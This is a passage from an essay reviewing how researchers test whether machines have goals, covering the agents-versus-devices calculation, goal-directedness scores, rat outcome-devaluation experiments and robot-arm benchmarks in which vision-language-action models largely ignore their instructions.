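Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs, $x$, and its outputs, $y$. To describe the system as a device is to give a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. To describe it as an agent is to give a goal and assume that the system mostly does what serves that goal best. The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal is right, so each side of the comparison is a weighted average, or mixture, over many candidates:

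$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the recorded outputs if the system follows rule $d$, and $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is their probability if it pursues goal $u$. The weights $w$ on each side add up to 1 and express how plausible each candidate was before the observer saw anything. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

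$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

Averaging prevents a collection of rules or goals from scoring well merely because it can fit any behaviour. Its probability is spread over all of those behaviours, so the one that actually occurs gets a low probability.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a yellow triangle that moves around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle is treated as a device, it responds only to its last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about $10^{14}$ fixed rules, and the calculation also allows for the triangle following a rule imperfectly. If it is treated as an agent, it is trying to reach one of the four balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. The results are negative log likelihoods, $-\ln P$, so a lower number means a better prediction,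 and each extra unit means that the observed moves were about 2.7 times less probable under that description.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the direct trip, the difference is 6.85, so the moves were about 940 times ($e^{6.85}$) more probable if the triangle wanted a balloon than if it was following a rule of this kind. The slow trip gives even stronger evidence of a goal, about 98,000 to 1, although the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the poor route. A clumsy humanoid could also give good evidence of a goal if the task was difficult enough.

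The random walk shows how such figures can mislead. The formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but only because the device explanation predicted its moves slightly less badly than the alternative. Giving all four moves an equal chance every time would have scored 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

In another trial, the triangle went straight until it met a wall, then turned. Orseau and colleagues think that an observer might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but less so after learning the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The calculation strongly favored the device explanation, but the only goals it included were the four balloons. The trial therefore showed that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon, without testing whether the rule predicted its movements better than a goal of avoiding walls.

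A trial with two destinations shows how much the list of permitted goals matters. The triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agent explanation scores 92.14 and the device explanation 64.49. Lower scores are better, so this clearly favours the device. If an agent may change its goal on the way, the agent explanation scores 30.30 and is clearly favoured. Allowing this is reasonable because people do change their minds, but it reverses the result without any change in the triangle's movements.

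A system's inner workings matter less in this test than one might expect. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network plays well without looking ahead, simply responding to the board. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. Similarly, "it stays upright" seems a better guide to what a humanoid will do after a push than reading ten million numbers from its balance network.

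### The example doll in numbers

The invented doll with three touch sites and three recordings is simple enough to put through the same test. Suppose that somebody touches each site ten times and that each site always gets its own recording. The device formula from *Agents and Devices* is

$$M_d = \prod_c \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + A - 1)!},$$

where $A$ is the number of possible outputs, $T_c$ is how often situation $c$ came up, and $T_{c,i}$ is how often output $i$ followed. The formula describes an observer who learns the rules by watching. At the first touch of the hand, each recording has a probability of $1/3$. After one "Hello" the probability of another is $2/4$, then $3/5$, and by the tenth touch it is $10/12$. Multiplied together, these give $1/66$ for each site. For all three sites the result is $(1/66)^3$, or 12.6 as a negative log likelihood.

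A goal that all three recordings serve equally well, such as making a sound when touched, gives no reason to expect one recording over another. Each response therefore has a probability of $1/3$, and the whole session has a probability of $(1/3)^{30}$, which is a score of 33.0. The rule predicts better by about $7 \times 10^8$ to 1. This calculation assumes an agent that never makes a mistake. Orseau and colleagues' agent formula allows for every possible rate of mistakes, which would add 3.4 to the goal's score and make it predict even worse than the rule.

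People who hear "Don't stop" are more likely to think the doll wants to be touched. If this recording is the best of the three at getting more touches, a doll that wants to be touched should play it at every site, but this one plays it only ten times out of thirty. The wish to be touched scores 34.5 under the agent formula, slightly worse than random guessing.

The version with the "arousal" counter is more deceptive. If someone touches its hand ten times quickly, it says "Hello" four times and then "Don't stop" six times. An observer who knows about the counter can treat low and high counts as separate situations, and the rules score 6.0. Otherwise, the observer can only track where it is touched, and the score rises to 9.5. Predicting from a wish to be touched scores 10.5. The rules therefore lead the desire by 88 to 1 for the informed observer but by less than 3 to 1 for the other, so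 over ten touches, hiding the counter is almost enough to make a lookup table seem to have a desire.

### A goal made to fit

The goals in these comparisons all concerned something beyond the recordings, but the mathematics doesn't require this. A goal of playing "Hello" when someone touches the doll's hand, "That feels nice" when they touch its shoulder and "Don't stop" when they touch its breast would predict all thirty responses perfectly.

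| Description of the doll | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules that the observer learns by watching | 12.6 |
| A goal that all three recordings serve equally | 33.0 |
| The goal of playing exactly these recordings at these sites | 0 |
| The same goal, as one of 27 equally likely goals of this kind | 3.3 |
| A fixed table of rules, as one of 27 equally likely tables | 3.3 |

With the made-to-fit goal, the odds favor treating the doll as an agent by 287,496 to 1. This figure assumes the right goal from the start, although there are 27 ways to assign three recordings to three sites. If the observer gives each of the 27 equal weight, the goal still predicts better than rules learned by watching. Its advantage disappears only when the rules are treated the same way, with equal weight on 27 fixed tables. The scores are then exactly the same, because "follow this table" and "want to follow this table" make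 the same predictions.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that for any deterministic (non-random) behaviour, there is a goal that only this behaviour serves best. They construct this goal by attributing to the system an odd belief that it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything else. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, hopes to recognise agents from their behaviour. The proof works only for deterministic systems, so a doll that always plays the same recording is uniquely optimal for some goal, but a chatbot that picks some of its words at random is not. This is a good reason not to treat optimality for some goal as a sign of a mind.

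Rohin Shah's example of a robot that only twitches illustrates the same point. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes a goal that matches the robot's behaviour, assigning a value of 1 to whatever the twitching actually brings about and 0 to everything else. The robot maximises this value perfectly, but that doesn't mean it would resist being stopped, whereas a robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible might.

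One of the two usual remedies is to give long descriptions less weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the description in bits. A goal that spells out the doll's whole table then gains little, since it is about as long as the table. But a device can be any program, including one that contains a general method for pursuing goals, so no goal can beat the devices by more than the penalty for that method's length. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. Everything may then start to look like an agent, because agents' planning is not penalized, so they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of goals to compensate. This adjustment is sensible, but no observation of a robot could show that two is the right factor.

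The other remedy is to leave the machine's own outputs out of the goal, so that only their effects on the world count.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the second remedy. In their main example a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. To find out whether the mouse is after the cheese, they take a utility function, $U$, that gives 1 for getting it and −1 otherwise, and work out how a creature with that goal would behave at every level of skill. For a single decision these behaviours have the form

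$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)},$$

where $s$ is the situation, $d$ is a possible action and $\beta$ stands for skill. At $\beta = 0$ the creature acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts the real one than random guessing does:

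$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because what counts is whether the result looks accidental.

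A system scores zero for any outcome that it can't affect, but the example doll can also score zero for an outcome that it does affect. We can treat each touch as a separate decision, with the recording as the action and a further touch as the outcome. If "Don't stop" brings more touches, and works equally well at every site, a doll that was trying to get touches would favour that recording everywhere. But if the user touches every site equally often, this doll plays all three recordings equally often. Random guessing is then the best fit, so the doll's MEG for being touched is exactly zero.

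However, if the goal covers pairs of a site and a recording, the doll gets the maximum of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, for each touch. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic system is fully goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of goals is broad enough, and they say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful. An observer therefore can't conclude from a chatbot's affectionate replies that it has an affectionate goal. The observer would have to choose an outcome outside the text, such as the owner coming home earlier, and test whether the replies make it more likely.

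They also prove that if a robot's actions are connected with a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high. Suppose a humanoid can please its owner only by putting a cup in the sink. Its behaviour can't support "it wants to please" more strongly than it supports some goal about where the cup ends up. Any further evidence would have to come from cases in which the owner is pleased although the cup isn't in the sink, or isn't pleased although it is.

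To compute MEG, researchers must know both what a machine did and what its other available actions would have led to. A recording shows only the first, so they have to be able to run different policies in the same surroundings. That is easy in a simulated grid, harder with a doll and expensive with a humanoid. The score also holds only for the situations that came up, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different first move leads them to different situations.

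### Missing cheese, a stone and the wrong level of detail

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so staying still is the best it can do.

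MacDermott and colleagues can partly answer this because both cases score zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may settle the case of the stone. But they point out that every behaviour scores zero in a grid without cheese, so a zero there doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. They are right, though this counts more against a careless reading of the score than against the score itself. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An observer who wants to know whether the mouse is looking for cheese can put it in a grid that has some.

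Dolls can be in the same position as the stone. A doll without arm motors that says it longs to hold its owner's hand will score zero for holding hands whatever its software is like, so the score is no evidence of whether it has that goal. An observer would have to put the same software in a body with arms, or examine the software directly.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. If the mouse goes to the cheese, it might want this piece or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. One can always add another condition to a goal, and often the mouse would have behaved the same way without it. Similarly, a humanoid that puts a cup in the sink might be aiming to put this cup there, to put any crockery there, or merely to make the table match a picture of an empty table.

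An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this can happen. Their simulated agent crossed a small grid beside a cliff, and they widened the target area from one square to four. The score for the target they had set fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a bigger target is less impressive. But when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal than the one its designers had given it explained its path better. Someone who only watched the agent would have credited it with a closely related but wrong goal.

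MEG is also harder to apply when two agents respond to each other, as when two mice want the same cheese and each watches the other. Its causal diagrams assume one agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable without this assumption. This matters for dolls because users respond to them. If a user touches the doll more gently after a certain recording, and it then plays another, their interaction may look purposeful even though only the user has a purpose.

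### Looking inside as well

Some researchers have responded by also examining the machine's internal states. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose checking whether a system's internal states change as beliefs should when new information comes in, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. They offer this as an alternative to comparing predictions.

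Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave detectable traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But this is a hard version of the problem, because very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by examining a network's activity while it worked. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through mazes to a target square. The model's activity contained a rough map of its own position and the target, along with some of its planned moves, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change its performance,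 as one would expect if the target was guiding it rather than a habit such as turning right.

The same model also did something the goal doesn't explain. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Neither a pure goal nor a simple rule fits this well. Perhaps the model had learned that keys are worth having. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to establish whether a model has a goal, partly because a model can fail from lack of ability as easily as from lack of a goal. Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes, and those failures alone don't show whether it lost track of the task or dropped the towel.

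### Agency and frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the doubt about goals to agency as a whole. Abel and colleagues split Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent into four conditions: a boundary, self-initiated action, a goal, and adaptation in pursuit of it. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

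Whether a teleoperated humanoid is the source of its own movements depends on whether the observer counts the worker who steers it as part of the system. More generally, whether something meets the causal definition of an agent depends on which variables the observer puts in the model. Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees could be described as having that temperature as its goal. They add that a "goal" that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with any behaviour. A frozen policy adapts in the sense that its output changes when its input does, but it always treats the same input in the same way.

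They call these choices arbitrary and do not say how to make them. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They would rather classify systems by how they process information: systems that only react, systems with internal states but fixed rules, and systems whose rules change with their own activity, which are the only kind that can be agents.

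Their own examples show how hard the problem is to avoid. They list classical on/off thermostats among the systems that only react, but "Bang Bang" thermostats among the systems with internal states, even though "bang bang" is an engineers' name for on/off control. They most likely meant the switch in one place and the whole feedback loop in the other. If so, they changed the boundary, which is the first of Abel and colleagues' four choices.

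### Does dependence on the observer make the verdict arbitrary?

A verdict can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but once that is fixed there is a right answer. Dennett similarly writes that everyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure "are perfectly objective".

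The comparison with speed is limited because physicists can convert a speed exactly from one frame to another, and no one has an equivalent formula for agency. The observer needs some reason to prefer one description of a machine to another, and Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a good one. He describes a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. Since one kind of input always leads to one kind of movement, there is no reason to say that the creature wants food. We are justified in saying that an animal wants food when it gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and those episodes have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food. Bennett calls this the unity condition.

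The touch recordings clearly fail by this standard. Three rules like "Hand pressed, play 'Hello'" cover every case and leave nothing for a desire to explain. The made-to-fit goal also fails, since it only repeats those rules. Adding the counter doesn't help, because the site pressed and one stored number still determine every output. Bennett would say the same of an animal that worked this way.

A goal can predict a humanoid's behavior much better than rules can. Suppose a humanoid meets a cup in thirty different places and has three ways of reaching for it, only one of which works in each place. It picks the right one every time. If the observer treats each place as a new situation, the rules have no earlier observations to draw on in any of them, and they score 33.0. The goal of getting the cup predicts every choice and has a better score of 3.4, even with an allowance for mistakes. The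 goal is ahead by nearly $7 \times 10^{12}$ to 1, almost the reverse of the doll's result.

But a critic could replace the thirty places with three, the left, the middle and the right of the table. If one way of reaching always works in each, the learned rules score 12.6, as they did for the doll, and the goal's lead shrinks to about 9,000 to 1. A critic who started with the rule "reach for the side where the cup is" could remove the lead altogether. We can settle this by testing cases that such a rule doesn't cover, such as a cup behind a bowl, or one that slips halfway to the sink. If the critic needs a new rule for each case while the goal keeps predicting correctly, there is a reason beyond taste to prefer the goal. Helix 2.5's successes in unfamiliar homes are some evidence of this kind.

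What the observer knows also matters. An engineer who has the doll's code can predict what it does perfectly without attributing desires to it. Dennett considers a more extreme case, in which Martians can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. A stockbroker could order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and words, all with the same effect on the market, and Dennett thinks the Martians would miss what these have in common. Similarly, the cup can reach the sink by many different movements. The doll has hardly any equivalent, since its three recordings don't lead to a common result that would explain why it plays each one where it does.

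Some machines are borderline cases. Orseau and colleagues count the thermostat as one, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally short and predict much the same things. The same is true of the servo in a doll's neck. Two careful people can both be right about everything it does and still disagree about whether it has a goal, even in the minimal sense.

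The result is more mixed for the chatbot in a doll. An owner who thinks of it as a devoted companion will predict its replies far better than an engineer with a list of the billions of numbers in its model, because no one could work out the replies from those numbers. But an owner who has set its "jealous" trait to the maximum could do about as well by remembering the setting. Assuming that the doll is devoted also does little to help the owner predict anything besides its words. A companion eager for its owner to come home should call out when it hears the front door, but a KOIBOT in its rest mode stays silent.

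## Testing by experiment: does behaviour change when the outcome changes?

An owner who only watches a doll can't tell whether it plays "Don't stop" because that brings more touches or because a table specifies that response. Both explanations predict the same recording as long as it has its usual effect. They predict different behaviour when somebody changes the effect, for instance by taking the hand away every time the doll plays the recording. A doll that spoke in order to be touched should then try something else, whereas a doll following a table should keep playing "Don't stop".

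Psychologists had the same problem with rats. They couldn't tell just by watching a rat press a lever for food whether it expected the food and wanted it, or pressing had become its response to the sight of the lever.

### Rats, levers and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by spoiling the food when the rats were away from the lever. They ran two experiments, with the same basic steps:

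1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also got another kind for free, whatever they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session.
2. The experimenters made one of the foods unpleasant by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The experimental group came to dislike the food it had worked for, and the control group came to dislike the free food.
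3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.
4. In a later test, in which pressing could earn food again, the experimenters checked that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

In both experiments, the rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats.

The control group matters because its rats had been ill too, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Withholding the food matters even more, because if pressing had delivered the spoiled food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now had an unpleasant result, and even a habit would have weakened. *Stimulus control of habits*, a later rat study, reports that rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the others while no food came, but pressed less once pressing produced food. Anyone who had run only the test with food would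 have wrongly concluded that the rats' pressing depended on what they expected to get.

In the 1981 test, nothing had happened at the lever to discourage pressing, so the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty. A rule such as "see lever, press" includes nothing about the food.

If an action is under goal-directed control, it should change when it leads to a different outcome or when the value of that outcome changes. Under habitual control, an animal or machine repeats what worked in training, regardless of the outcome's current value. Psychologists test whether behaviour depends on that value by making the outcome less desirable, which they call outcome devaluation. Another test changes what the action leads to, for example by making a lever press prevent food from arriving.

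### Overtraining, and the trouble with finding habits in people

Adams followed this up in 1982 by varying the amount of training. One group of rats made 100 rewarded presses before the food became unpleasant, and another made 500. When tested without food, the 100-press group pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but the 500-press group pressed just as much. So practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, although later animal studies have not always reproduced this.

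The effect has been hard to find in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in adults in 2009, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) described five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that extra repetition did not increase habitual responding, although participants said their responses felt more automatic. One possible reason is that people need weeks or months of repetition to form a habit. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that the companion test did not detect habits either, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

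These failures concern the step from goal-directed action to habit, and don't cast doubt on the original finding that moderately trained rats press less for food they have come to dislike. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) raises a more awkward problem for anyone testing a robot. If the experimenters don't reduce the value of the outcome enough, people keep working for it because they still want it, and their goal-directed action is mistaken for a habit. Similarly, a robot that carries on as before may never have registered the change.

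Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. Many equate habits with the kind of reinforcement learning that ranks actions by past rewards without predicting their results. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues discuss the alternative that habits involve no value, and that an action grows stronger in a situation merely because the animal often does it there. In one of their simulations, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the rewards switched after 1,000 trials. The part of the program that tracked value soon favoured B, but the habit part kept favouring A until the program had been choosing B for some time.

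If this account is right, a robot that learned by imitation is closer to acting from habit than one that learned from reward. Its training strengthens whatever the demonstrators usually did in a given scene, regardless of the outcome. Oddly, the robot would have acquired the habit from someone else's repetitions.

### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea behind these experiments to define an agent, whether animal or machine, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm counts as an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't count, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

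The definition also rules out goals made to fit whatever the machine does, such as a doll's supposed goal of playing exactly the recordings it plays. A goal that consists only of the machine's own outputs has no further consequences for an experimenter to change, so it can't help the machine pass the test.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability $p = 0.75$ it ends up where it chose to go, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways, by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there:

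$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30.$$

If the experimenter now usually puts the cheese on the left, making $q = 0.1$, the two figures swap. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had the chance to discover the change, should start choosing left. The same formula applies when the ice changes.

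| Chance of ending up where it chose, $p$ | Chance that the cheese is on the right, $q$ | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The test in the last row is the hardest to pass by accident. Both things have changed and the changes cancel out, so the mouse should choose the right-hand side again. A creature that switched sides whenever something changed would get this wrong.

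The test works only if the mouse can find out that the outcome has changed. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the grid repeatedly, with each change lasting long enough for it to learn from earlier rounds. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once and the mouse goes to the old place, that shows nothing about what the mouse wants.

Two more checks show what the mouse's goal is. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. In the second, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. The mouse should then stop adjusting to anything, and if it keeps changing its choices, it must be doing so for some other reason.

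Kenton and colleagues discuss the method's limits. If the experimenter's model leaves out the cheese, the mouse will appear to want to be in a certain square. The method can also count two agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot that both work to satisfy the same preference, as a single agent. In that case it would not show whether the robot has a goal apart from its owner's.

### Why a thermostat passes only with its makers

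If somebody rewires a heater to cool, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and the process that created it, considered together, do adapt.

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that most policies from reinforcement learning fail this test. Once engineers freeze a policy, a change in what its actions lead to can't alter it. Training it again in the changed world will produce a different policy, so the training process passes the test. This contradicts Butlin's view that a frozen policy can be an agent because of how it learned.

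If a new fabric makes one of π\*0.6's folding movements useless, for example, the robot will keep making that movement until its next round of practice. The robot, the training program and the people who mark the attempts adapt together.

A talking doll passes the test in a similar way if we count its maker as part of the system, since the maker would presumably replace "Don't stop" if customers hated it. But in the doll's case, a person does all of the adapting. In both cases, the part the owner takes home doesn't adapt.

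A robot with a frozen policy can sometimes still adjust to new conditions. If a walking robot's network receives the last few joint readings, those readings can indicate that the floor is slippery, and the network can shorten the robot's steps without any change to its weights. To someone watching, the robot has changed its walk because its old steps stopped working, but the policy has not adapted, since it still maps readings to steps in the same way. Engineers who vary the floor in simulation are trying to produce this behaviour.

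Including the training process can also reveal a goal that designers thought they had removed. One proposal for making recommendation systems safer is to train them on *predicted* clicks, so that they are not rewarded for changing a user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build the predictor from records of how past users behaved. If people reacted differently to what the system showed them, the predictor would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would therefore still adapt to how it influences people. A company that trained a doll's chatbot on predictions of its customers' responses could make the same mistake.

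### Moving the salad dressing

Robotics researchers usually run a simpler test, changing the scene or the instruction to see whether a trained controller still does the right thing. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The arm is not a humanoid, but it runs the same kind of vision-language-action model as many humanoids.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A model can therefore score above 90% by repeating what it did in training. When the researchers made larger changes, success fell to 0% in some settings.

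The arm's movements are more informative than the scores. In one task, the arm was told to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. When the researchers put alphabet soup in the dressing's place, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters, it made almost the same movements as before and still went for the salad dressing. This is the behaviour we would expect if the arm were linking a familiar scene to a familiar movement, rather than pursuing a goal of getting the dressing into the basket.

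Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept the task the same and varied seven features of the situation. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Objects added or moved | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
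| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |

These large drops in performance don't show that the models lack goals. Someone wearing glasses that shift everything sideways will also miss a cup, however much they want it. The fairly good results for rewording aren't clear evidence of goals, because a robot that ignored the words would also do well.

When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the tasks that involve different objects. When they named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. They concluded that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

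### Do the models really ignore the instruction?

Later results show that this conclusion is a little too strong. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three models new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. They recorded how often the arm did the new task and how often it did the one it had practised in that scene. The first two columns of figures are for the ordinary LIBERO tasks, and the last two are for the new instructions.

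| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | Did the new task | Did the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

One of LIBERO's four groups of tasks is an exception to the averages. Its scene is always the same, so only the instruction distinguishes its ten tasks. In this group, π0.5 succeeded 98.0% of the time with an instruction and 10.2% without one, about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. So the model did use the instruction when it had no other way to identify the task. In the other groups, the view of the table was usually enough to identify the task during training.

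Lack of skill was only part of the problem. In one set of scenes, π0.5 carried out 24.4% of the new instructions. When Fang and colleagues removed the object it had been trained on, it carried out 54.4% of the same instructions. The familiar object had been drawing the arm away from tasks it could do, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer likes.

They also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence. They computed the arm's movement once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerated the difference:

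$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is the model's normal movement. The experiment with π0.5 used $\omega = 1.5$. If the words had no effect, the difference would be zero and exaggerating it would change nothing. Instead, π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction 40.5% of the time, up from 30.8%, and its success rate rose from 13.2% to 16.8%. This means the instruction was already affecting the arm's movement, but too weakly.

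Slightly more balanced training can help a lot. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations of one task and few or none of its alternatives. With no demonstrations of putting the cup in a basket, the model failed all ten attempts. With two, it succeeded in eight of ten. Picking the cup on the right remained difficult, with two successes in ten attempts after two demonstrations.

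### Newer results from 2026

High scores on unchanged tasks are no longer very informative. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), all six models scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on ordinary LIBERO. Newer models also handle many scene changes better than earlier ones did. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 98.2% on the original scenes and 87.8% across LIBERO-Plus's changes. It succeeds 96.2% of the time when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, compared with 6.6% for π0 a year earlier.

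Models that learned by imitation still do much worse when the task changes. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-PRO was 96.4% with a reworded instruction, 86.5% with altered objects, 26.6% with objects in swapped positions and 26.0% with a changed task. Other researchers report only 1% to 2% for the same model on changed tasks, perhaps because they used a different version of the model or the tasks. Both results for changed tasks are far below the rate for reworded instructions, which suggests that π0.5 copes with new words mainly when the old movement is still correct.

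A model can also follow an instruction only partly. *InstructMove* (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in it. The policy reached the new target in 72% of trials, almost as often as the original one (74%). But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the policy still reached for something 99% of the time and lifted something 66% of the time. So the instruction affected which object the arm reached for, but hardly affected whether it reached. A policy with the goal of fetching the named object should have searched for it or stopped.

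*LangForce* (2026) compared a model that received instructions with one that never did, even in training, on 24 simulated tabletop tasks for humanoids. The first succeeded 47.8% of the time and the second 44.6%. A humanoid that does what its owner asks may therefore be doing what it would have done without the request.

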